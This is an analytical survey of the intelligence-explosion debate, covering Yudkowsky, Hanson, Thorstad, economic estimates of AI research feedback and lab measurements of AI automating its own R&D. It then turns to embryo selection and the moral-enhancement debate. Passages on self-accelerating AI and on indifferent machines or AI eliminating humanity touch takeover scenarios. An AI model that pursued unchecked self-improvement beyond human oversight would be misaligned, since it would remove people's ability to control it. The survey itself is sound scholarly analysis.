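The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart also had an institute named for this idea, the Bootstrap Institute. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights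 as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users over time.

Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own resources. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

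Engelbart's failure is good evidence that excellent tools can give a clever team little help in making further improvements. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the mouse did not change its users' brains. Yudkowsky made this point more fully in his 2013 paper. People have repeatedly reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself. It would still need Hanson's thousands of small insights, though a large population of AIs might supply them.

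The 2013 paper illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces, on average, by causing fissions. The reaction dies out if that number is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

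Yudkowsky says explicitly that minds need not behave like uranium. The example does show that feedback can be strong but slow, or weak but fast. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory gets its returns late, while one that rewrites its own software gets them almost at once. (His multiplication number is a different quantity from the exponent k in the equation above. A reactor above 1 grows exponentially, which corresponds to k = 1.)

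He described three outcomes and the evidence people give for each. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink too quickly to sustain improvement. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work w may yield only log(w) of improvement. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work raises the next round's yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also argues from complexity theory that machine design will plausibly show the diminishing returns seen in chess. It concludes that advocates of the explosion have the burden of proof.

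Yudkowsky calls steady exponential growth "intelligence combustion." The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of intelligent agents who reinvest their gains. Someone who takes the economy as a guide will expect AI to raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

To support the full explosion, he pointed to human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which one might expect if each step in intelligence required exponentially more selection. In a note he called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison suggests that b was not very large during one part of human evolution, when the selection process itself did not become more intelligent. It provides no estimate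 of a, the extra research that a more intelligent designer would do.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence and questions only the growth predicted after that. He notes that the usual forecasts are extreme. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such claims start out improbable and need very strong evidence. A 1960 model of human population growth similarly projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

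Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry offset an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity with vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Machines that took over the research would still face the harder problems that remain.

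Everyone in the dispute can accept this, since the outcome depends on how fast research gets harder. In the chip figures, difficulty rose eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly a seventh more research than the one before. That makes *r* about 1.14 in Yudkowsky's sum, which then totals less than five years. The best-known example of declining research productivity would therefore barely delay his explosion if his other assumptions held.

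Those other assumptions are much less secure, and Thorstad has a good argument against them. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose building and testing the new chips takes a tenth of Yudkowsky's first two-year cycle and never gets faster. Each doubling then takes at least about ten weeks, so computing power never becomes infinite, though it could still double five times a year. A bottleneck like this rules out the vertical curve but allows progress far faster than anything on record.

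Physical limits could stop growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. But we cannot infer from a limit on transistors how intelligent a machine could become before reaching it.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration found that computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers' intelligence grew as much.

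The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400-point increase multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad can fairly answer that anyone who prefers to measure progress by the odds has to explain why they measure the ability to design minds.

Thorstad is most convincing when he responds to Chalmers. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing, with only relatively small advantages in design ability over an average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries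 may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

Thorstad does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten a process that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A burst that died out after only a few doublings could still produce machines well beyond human ability.

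### Estimating the feedback in AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, so researchers can try to measure the feedback. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made the most systematic attempt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to complete automation. They ask instead whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

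Their central variable is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer can reach the same performance with less computing power. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the effects together, the acceleration sustains itself. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and below 1% it tapers off. The percentage increase in the rate is the exponent k, with algorithmic efficiency in place of intelligence.

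Part of the effect has nothing to do with AI researchers. Existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this effect alone falls well short of the threshold. The new part is a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. To estimate the whole, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers and ask whether the product is above 1:

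1. *The return to research*, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes this number 1.
2. *The gain in research effort from more capable AI.* They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. *The gain in capability from better algorithms.* They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks.

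For the product to exceed 1, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate from recent history. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain.

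The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. A trial published in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Engineering is also only part of research, so even a true fourfold gain for engineers would mean a smaller gain for research as a whole. These points suggest that the real number is below 9%.

Other uncertainties could reverse the result. The threshold is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but a more recent estimate for the whole process of developing a model is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown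 100-fold in six months. An average over two years may also hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution of each new point is probably growing.

In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is most useful for showing which numbers matter, and only the companies know most of them.

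### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, similarly argues that public benchmarks show what a model can do but cannot show how much it speeds up the development of the next one. On CORE-Bench, for example, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to a near-perfect score fifteen months later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, agree that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and propose other indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

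In September 2026, Anthropic published such an indicator, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which offers the public a regular view of how much of the company's research AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company compiled its index from internal records such as Slack messages and graded the work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5, where an AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself.

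These figures are also self-reported, and they measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If Claude takes over about a quarter of the tasks and completes each at the pace of the person who used to do it, the index rises by 26 points and research moves no faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes more participation by AI from a sustained process in which the gains of one cycle increase the capacity for the next.

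OpenAI's evidence has a similar limitation, since it measures spending on AI, an input to research, rather than progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a company chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI each day. The amount was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers quickly make heavy use of each better model. But the fourfold rise in spending between June and August may have produced much less than four times the progress.

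Two of Anthropic's own measurements come closer to output. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in an AI project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The second result is more interesting because critics often say AI can carry out research but lacks the judgement to direct it.

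Producing more code does not speed up progress proportionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code Claude produces. Review is thus a practical example of Thorstad's bottleneck. Computer scientists call the principle Amdahl's law. When one stage of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining stage limits the overall speed.

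### Where the loop could break

METR has also tested AI on a small research problem outside the companies' control, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from an AI model suggested that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. METR calls this figure very uncertain.

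METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already made the easy improvements, but an AI improving its own software would soon be in the same position.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may clear them in an afternoon, but its picking rate that day is weak evidence about the rest of the tree. On this view, a laboratory that hands its work to AI could progress rapidly for a short time and then return to roughly its old pace.

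Cunningham and colleagues show how such a spurt could end. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If each costs $50 at the start, making the second a thousand times cheaper reduces the total from $100 to just over $50. Further improvements to the second process could then save at most five cents more. There can also be a limit to how much a single process can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

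Computing power could be a bottleneck of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. If so, an automated laboratory might find excellent new algorithms and still have to wait for bigger computers to benefit from them. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have such computers, and researchers with a fixed supply of computing power might find others. Growth in computing power also depends on money, electricity and public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

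AI progress can also feed back through the economy. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop is slower than rewriting software, but it can relieve the shortages of chips and data that would stop the faster loop. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calibration, so the total feedback may be stronger than they estimated.

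Even a sustained acceleration might be confined to a narrow set of abilities. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and these tasks also help most with building AI. AI could therefore speed up its own development while its skill at medicine, negotiation or teaching lagged behind. Companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, so Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common inference that general superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues take the possibility of narrow acceleration seriously but note that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would then help with everything else.

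## Changing human brains to raise intelligence and improve character

Vinge's fourth possible route to greater-than-human intelligence was using biology to improve the human brain. An enhanced person would begin with ordinary human feelings, so nobody would have to design those feelings from scratch. But natural selection has been adjusting brains for hundreds of millions of years and may have left few easy improvements.

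### Why people are not cleverer already

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page setting out a rule he called Algernon's Law: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." In Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, surgeons make a mouse named Algernon brilliant for a short time.

If one mutation could make people much cleverer with no drawbacks, it would probably have turned up over thousands of generations, its carriers would have left more children, and everyone would now have it. Since nobody does, either no single mutation makes people much cleverer, or any that does had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. A pill or an operation that causes the same change in the brain will probably have the same drawbacks.

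On his 1996 page *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky limited the rule to simple *major* enhancements and compared it to Murphy's law. Engineers know that things don't always go wrong, but they build better bridges if they expect it. By 2002 he had added "probably" to the rule.

The drawbacks are harms to reproduction, mostly in Stone Age conditions, and a person today might happily accept some of them. Yudkowsky also thought that designers could combine changes that are harmful individually but compensate for each other. Evolution would need an enormous time to find such a combination, because each change has to survive before the others arrive. His plan was to create specialists, people with one extraordinary ability and several weak ones. He guessed that particular emotions activate particular abilities, so that constantly stimulating the right emotional centre in childhood would draw more neurons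 to the matching ability. He proposed a year of tests on chimpanzees and then on children, with the children's own consent, but admitted that there was basically no way to predict the side effects.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the same suspicion into a test for any proposed enhancement. If the change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

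- *Changed tradeoffs.* People no longer live in the conditions they evolved for, so a change that once cost too much may now be worth making.
- *Value discordance.* Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people want other things as well. A mediocre technician who could never design a BMW can still turn one into a container for collecting rain.
- *Evolutionary restrictions.* People have tools and materials that were unavailable to evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg use this answer cautiously, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the best ones.

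Their best example of a changed tradeoff is food. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns about 60%. A brain that used more energy could have caused a hunter-gatherer to starve, whereas many people in rich countries would like to burn more calories. The birth canal also used to limit the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. A treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or prolonged it in infancy, would therefore pass the test.

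Passing the test only means that the evolutionary objection has an answer. Brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.33, so it accounts for roughly a ninth of the differences in that ability between people, and adding tissue to one person's brain might not have even that effect. Drugs that keep people awake, such as modafinil, do worse on the test because sleep has functions besides saving energy, and researchers understand them poorly.

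*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) recounts how Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the change and then adds a second gene variant to dull the pain. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's compensating package. Such packages are hard to design because the second change may need a third, and even twenty possible edits can be combined in more than a million ways.

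### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection avoids much of this difficulty because it adds nothing new to the genome. It relies on the many common genetic variants that already differ between people, most of which have tiny effects on test scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. A clinic fertilises several of a couple's eggs in the laboratory.
2. Technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA.
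3. A computer adds up the estimated effects of each embryo's variants. The estimates come from comparing the DNA and the test results or schooling of very large numbers of people. Geneticists call the total a polygenic score.
4. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

The benefit depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. Suppose the score captures a share *v* of the variance in IQ across the population. Siblings differ less than strangers do, because they draw their genes from the same two parents, and among them the score captures only about half as much variance. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the best of *n* embryos should on average exceed the typical one by

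gain = 15 × √(v/2) × i(n)

Here i(n) is the average height of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

| Embryos | v = 0.05 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

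The last column is a rough upper limit. It assumes that the genetic differences a score can add up account for half the variance in IQ, and that the score captures all of them. Existing scores capture far less. The table also assumes that every embryo could become a healthy child, and few couples have as many as ten embryos to choose from.

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%. Making the score more accurate helps more, which gives some support to Chalmers's suggestion that genetic techniques might make human reproduction an extendible method. But even selection with a perfect score is limited to the best combination of genes available from two parents, so further gains have to wait until their children grow up and have children of their own.

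If every couple in the world chose from ten embryos and a generation took 25 years, average IQ would rise by about two points a decade with *v* at 0.1. That is slower than the three points a decade that Hanson cited as already happening without selection. With *v* at 0.5, average IQ would rise by four to five points a decade, at least until selection began to use up the variation.

For this to become recursive self-improvement, the cleverer children would have to improve the method. A child selected in 2026 could begin a research career around 2050. If each generation improved the technique enough to double the gain, from 5 points to 10, then 20, then 40, the total rise would be an astonishing 75 points, but it would take a century. In Yudkowsky's calculation about thinking programs, the intervals shrank because faster minds finished their work sooner, while cleverer children would still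 take about twenty years to grow up.

Biologists might avoid part of the delay if they learned to grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells. They could then run several rounds of selection in laboratory dishes, and only the last embryo would become a child. That child would have the gains of several generations of selection but would still need two decades to become a scientist, so the feedback through better researchers would be no faster.

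### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, agrees that inherited gains would be slow, and expects them to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. His faster route is for adults, whom he calls biohackers, to edit their own genes. They would change a few genes at first and hundreds later. The edits would make them better at genetics, which would help them plan the next edits. They might also grow new neurons and reshape their skulls to make room for them.

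Even though this kind of loop doesn't have to wait for a new generation, it still has to wait for results. Pearce admits that proper trials in humans would take decades because we live so long, and that they would be hard to control because only identical twins share all their genes. He doubts that ethics committees would approve most of them, and hopes instead that computers will simulate combinations of edits in advance. But a simulation good enough to predict how an edit changes someone's thinking would require much of the knowledge that the trials were supposed to provide. If AI supplied that knowledge, much of the intelligence explosion would be happening in the AI.

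Pearce's explosion would also improve more than problem-solving. He calls the result "full-spectrum superintelligence", which includes the mathematical and rule-following skill that IQ tests measure, but also unified perception, a self, a sense of what matters, the ability to explore unfamiliar states of consciousness, and the ability to take another being's perspective. Because Pearce considers empathy part of intellect, he thinks it has to increase as intellect does.

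Pearce's model for this is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone else cut themselves may feel a stab of pain too. He thinks a mind with a perfected version of it could not hurt anyone wantonly, because it would feel the pain of everyone it hurt. He considers the obvious counterexample of a sociopath who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. Pearce replies that the sociopath doesn't grasp what the suffering is like for the victim, and that this is an intellectual failure because the victim's experience is a real feature of the world. He thinks ordinary selfish people make the same mistake to a smaller degree.

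Counting empathy as part of intelligence has some merit. A person who has never had a migraine probably underestimates how bad one is, and may be less helpful because of it. But if intelligence includes empathy by definition, the claim that raising it makes minds more moral is much less interesting. We would still need to know whether the intelligence that designs better minds comes with empathy, and Pearce himself describes machines that could rearrange the world's matter without caring about anyone.

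Even real empathy does not determine how someone will act. A nurse who felt every patient's pain might take better care of them, or she might ask to stop working with patients. Pearce thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, because a compassionate person who wanted above all to end suffering, and who was competent with bioweapons, might conclude that everyone should die. He would attribute this conclusion to the limits of present human understanding, but he gives no independent reason to think that more understanding would change such a person's mind.

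### Changing motives directly

Philosophers outside the transhumanist movement have debated improving people's motives directly, rather than relying on greater intelligence to improve them. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas sought a counterexample to the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. Critics often object that enhanced people would gain at the expense of others, for example by outcompeting them for jobs. Douglas pointed out that this objection is much weaker if people enhance their concern for others.

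Douglas defines moral enhancement as people changing themselves in a way that can reasonably be expected to give them better future motives, taken together, than they would otherwise have had. One motive may get worse if the others improve enough. An attempt that fails still counts if the expectation was reasonable. The change need not be medical, so overcoming a prejudice by reflecting on it also qualifies. Douglas deliberately makes no claim that such people will act better, and his definition also leaves out whether they know what is right.

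Moral theories differ on which motives are good. Douglas avoids most of this disagreement by looking for "counter-moral emotions", which are bad motives or get in the way of good ones on any plausible theory. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and an impulse towards violent aggression. A racist aversion can distort someone's reasoning about who deserves a job and prevent sympathy for the person who doesn't get it. Weakening the aversion would therefore help whether good conduct depends on reasoning or on feeling. He accepts that aggression is sometimes useful, such as when a passer-by has to stop an attack in the street, and claims only that reducing some emotions would be an improvement in some circumstances.

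A Kantian could object that only reasoning has moral worth, so merely changing a feeling cannot improve anyone. Douglas replies that removing a feeling may allow a person to reason properly. He also imagines a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by the other marchers and comes home hating Jews much less. The man's motives have clearly improved, although he went for a racist reason and no argument persuaded him.

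*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* proposes a stricter test. A change passes only if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in some situation, and no less likely to do so in any other situation or towards anyone else. A drug that made a father much more considerate of strangers but slightly less attentive to his own children would fail this test, though Douglas could still count it as a moral enhancement.

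### The argument from catastrophe

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the subject its urgency in a 2008 paper. Their argument, as Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes it, has five steps:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equally great amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it possible for ever smaller groups, or even single individuals, to harm millions.
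3. In a population as large as humanity's, some people are bound to want to do this, unless there is extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement arrives.

They concluded that if safe and effective moral enhancement ever becomes available, there are strong reasons to make it compulsory.

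John Harris, a philosopher who supports most kinds of enhancement, attacked the first step hardest. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes, and said that one can almost never save 32 lives as quickly. Harris answered with Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in 2009 jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board. He also cited the eradication of smallpox, which still saves lives every year.

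Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else had put them in danger. Most drivers could kill people by driving into a crowd on any day, but most will never have a chance to save as many. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. On a larger scale, somebody could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but nobody could guarantee that it will continue forever.

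This is a good defence of the first step. It shows that destroyers have an advantage over rescuers, but not how large the advantage is in practice. That depends partly on defences that cognitive enhancement might improve, such as faster vaccine development.

Harris's objection to the third step is more damaging. He notes that moral enhancement would at best reduce malevolence, while Persson and Savulescu themselves hold that a very few malevolent people are enough for disaster. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy the world if he could, which makes 800 people in a population of eight billion. If a treatment worked on everyone it reached but missed 1% of people at random, eight of them would remain, and the most dangerous people would probably try hardest to avoid it. Harris adds, following the astronomer Martin Rees, that an incompetent person may also cause a catastrophe. Persson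 and Savulescu agree about incompetence, but say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient.

On the last two steps, Harris accuses them of wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement while people die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. They deny this. Progress can be bad in one respect without being bad overall, and they want science to continue because moral enhancement depends on it. (In a later paper they did speculate that technological development had been bad overall since the mid-twentieth century, as long as people cannot handle its weapons responsibly.)

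In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would delay moral enhancement too, if moral enhancement needs major scientific advances that cognitive enhancement would help scientists make. They propose to give cognitive enhancers first to the researchers who work on moral enhancement. Once those researchers have succeeded, anyone else who wants cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement as well. This would shrink the dangerous group, those with cognitive but not moral enhancement, but its members would be highly trained in how to alter human brains.

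### Whether better reasoning is enough

Harris thinks that most moral enhancement is already cognitive, and he uses racism as an example. A fear of spiders may be a brute reaction, but racists usually hold false beliefs about other people and generalise recklessly from a few cases, and education can correct these mistakes. He says that education, public disapproval and legislation have dramatically reduced racism in a hundred years, without direct intervention in anyone's brain.

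Persson and Savulescu agree that learning the truth helps, but doubt that it removes all xenophobic reactions. They point to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as evidence that hostility can persist in societies that seem tolerant and break out when conditions get worse. They also cite Harris's own admission that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, a problem that more knowledge seems unlikely to solve.

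This reply refutes the claim that cognitive enhancement is always enough, but it doesn't show that a drug would do better. Harris's examples combine knowledge with shame and law, which influence people's motives from outside. A landlord who wants to turn away a black tenant may decide not to because he expects a fine, even if his beliefs and feelings haven't changed.

Harris also fears that drugs would weaken the wrong emotions. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, he argues that a strong aversion to someone who tortures people we love is part of morality. He doubts that any treatment could reduce racist aversion without also reducing this kind. Persson and Savulescu answer that a sense of justice can keep anger in proportion. It can in people, but a treatment for aggression would need to leave that sense intact.

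Harris's best-known objection concerns freedom. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and Harris holds that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that if freedom is compatible with our choices having fixed causes, causing people to want the right thing need not make them less free. If freedom instead requires choices without fixed causes, they argue, no treatment can fully control a free person. Douglas adds, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, that having the capacity to be good is different from regularly using it, and that a treatment may help people use it.

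Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that the debate treats cognitive and moral enhancement as separate aims when they overlap. On their view, enhancing someone cognitively means helping them flourish as a thinker, which requires more than knowledge. They describe Derek, who memorises baseball statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more than most people, but his intellectual life has gone wrong because he lacks wisdom. Since wisdom is also a moral good, anyone who really aims at cognitive enhancement is partly aiming at moral enhancement.

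Carter and Gordon are probably right about Derek. But Persson and Savulescu are worried about what a pill might do. A pill that improved memory would let Derek learn the statistics faster, and a biologist planning an epidemic could use it too. Carter and Gordon may say that this is not cognitive enhancement in the full sense, but the biologist would be just as dangerous whatever we call it. They do not claim that cognitive enhancement is always enough for moral enhancement, and Persson and Savulescu do not deny that the two sometimes help each other. By 2016 the sides had moved closer in one respect, with Persson and Savulescu (2016) arguing in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, still insisted on the difference between improving morality and making people more motivated to be moral.

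### What drugs might change

Most of the proposed interventions are existing drugs and hormones. Carter and Gordon list oxytocin, SSRI antidepressants (which act on serotonin), the stimulant Ritalin, and the heart drug propranolol. A well-known 2005 experiment linked oxytocin with trust, but later experiments have not reliably reproduced the effect. Trust is also not always good. Pearce warns that people with more oxytocin might be easy to exploit if others did not take it, and that oxytocin may increase hostility to outsiders by strengthening bonds within a group. He also considers MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people feel loving for a few hours but may damage the neurons that use serotonin.

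Another difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as moral improvement. Carter and Gordon cite two studies of the drug propranolol. One found less unconscious racial bias in people who took it. The other found fewer utilitarian judgments, meaning that people became less willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. Almost everyone would call the first change an improvement. A utilitarian might call the second a deterioration, while someone who believes in strict individual rights might welcome it. We cannot say whether the drug made these people morally better overall without choosing between moral theories. Even then, a change in how people answer questions in a laboratory may have little effect on how they treat other people.

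Electrical or magnetic brain stimulation seems to have no more general an effect. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation is likely to change how people tend to make some moral decisions but not others. Persson and Savulescu concede that developing effective techniques of any kind will take time, "quite possibly too much time".

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Robert Sparrow asks whether such changes would be moral improvements even if they were reliable. He distinguishes changing what people do, what they feel, and the reasons they act on. Sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody thinks it makes the attacker a better person. Whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing, but it can also give someone the courage to start a fight. Someone who helps for the right reason does so because another person needs it, and would have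 acted differently if there had been no need. A drug that increases love in general does so regardless of such facts.

If a drug prevented murders, consequentialists could reasonably want people to take it, whatever it did to those people's reasons for acting. But Sparrow's point matters to consequentialists too, because a feeling that doesn't respond to circumstances will sometimes lead to bad results. For instance, compassion for the person in front of us can make us forget ten people elsewhere who need help more.

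### Who decides which people are better

Sparrow accepts that taking drugs to control themselves may sometimes make people more autonomous. He is much more worried about people using drugs on others. A teacher has to give reasons, and the pupil can in principle answer back and change the teacher's mind. Someone who secretly puts a drug in the pupil's milk treats the pupil as an object. Sparrow thinks this difference remains even if both methods leave the pupil's brain in the same state.

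The "God machine" is an imaginary device of Savulescu and Persson's that would step in only when someone was about to choose a gravely immoral act. They argue that it leaves everyone who chooses well as free as before. Sparrow disagrees, and compares such people to slaves with a kind master, an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The slaves aren't free even if the master never gives an order, because he could. This objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The machine's defenders can answer that the people it saved from murder would have lost more freedom than the would-be murderer did, but they would then be conceding that it takes away some freedom and that this needs to be justified.

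Plans to improve people by choosing their genes or correcting their characters can also be criticised as eugenics. In the twentieth century, eugenic programmes sterilised many people against their will because officials considered them unfit. Transhumanists answer that individuals should choose for themselves. Bostrom's warning against central plans is consistent with this answer, and Pearce's biohackers do not want any government to control their genes.

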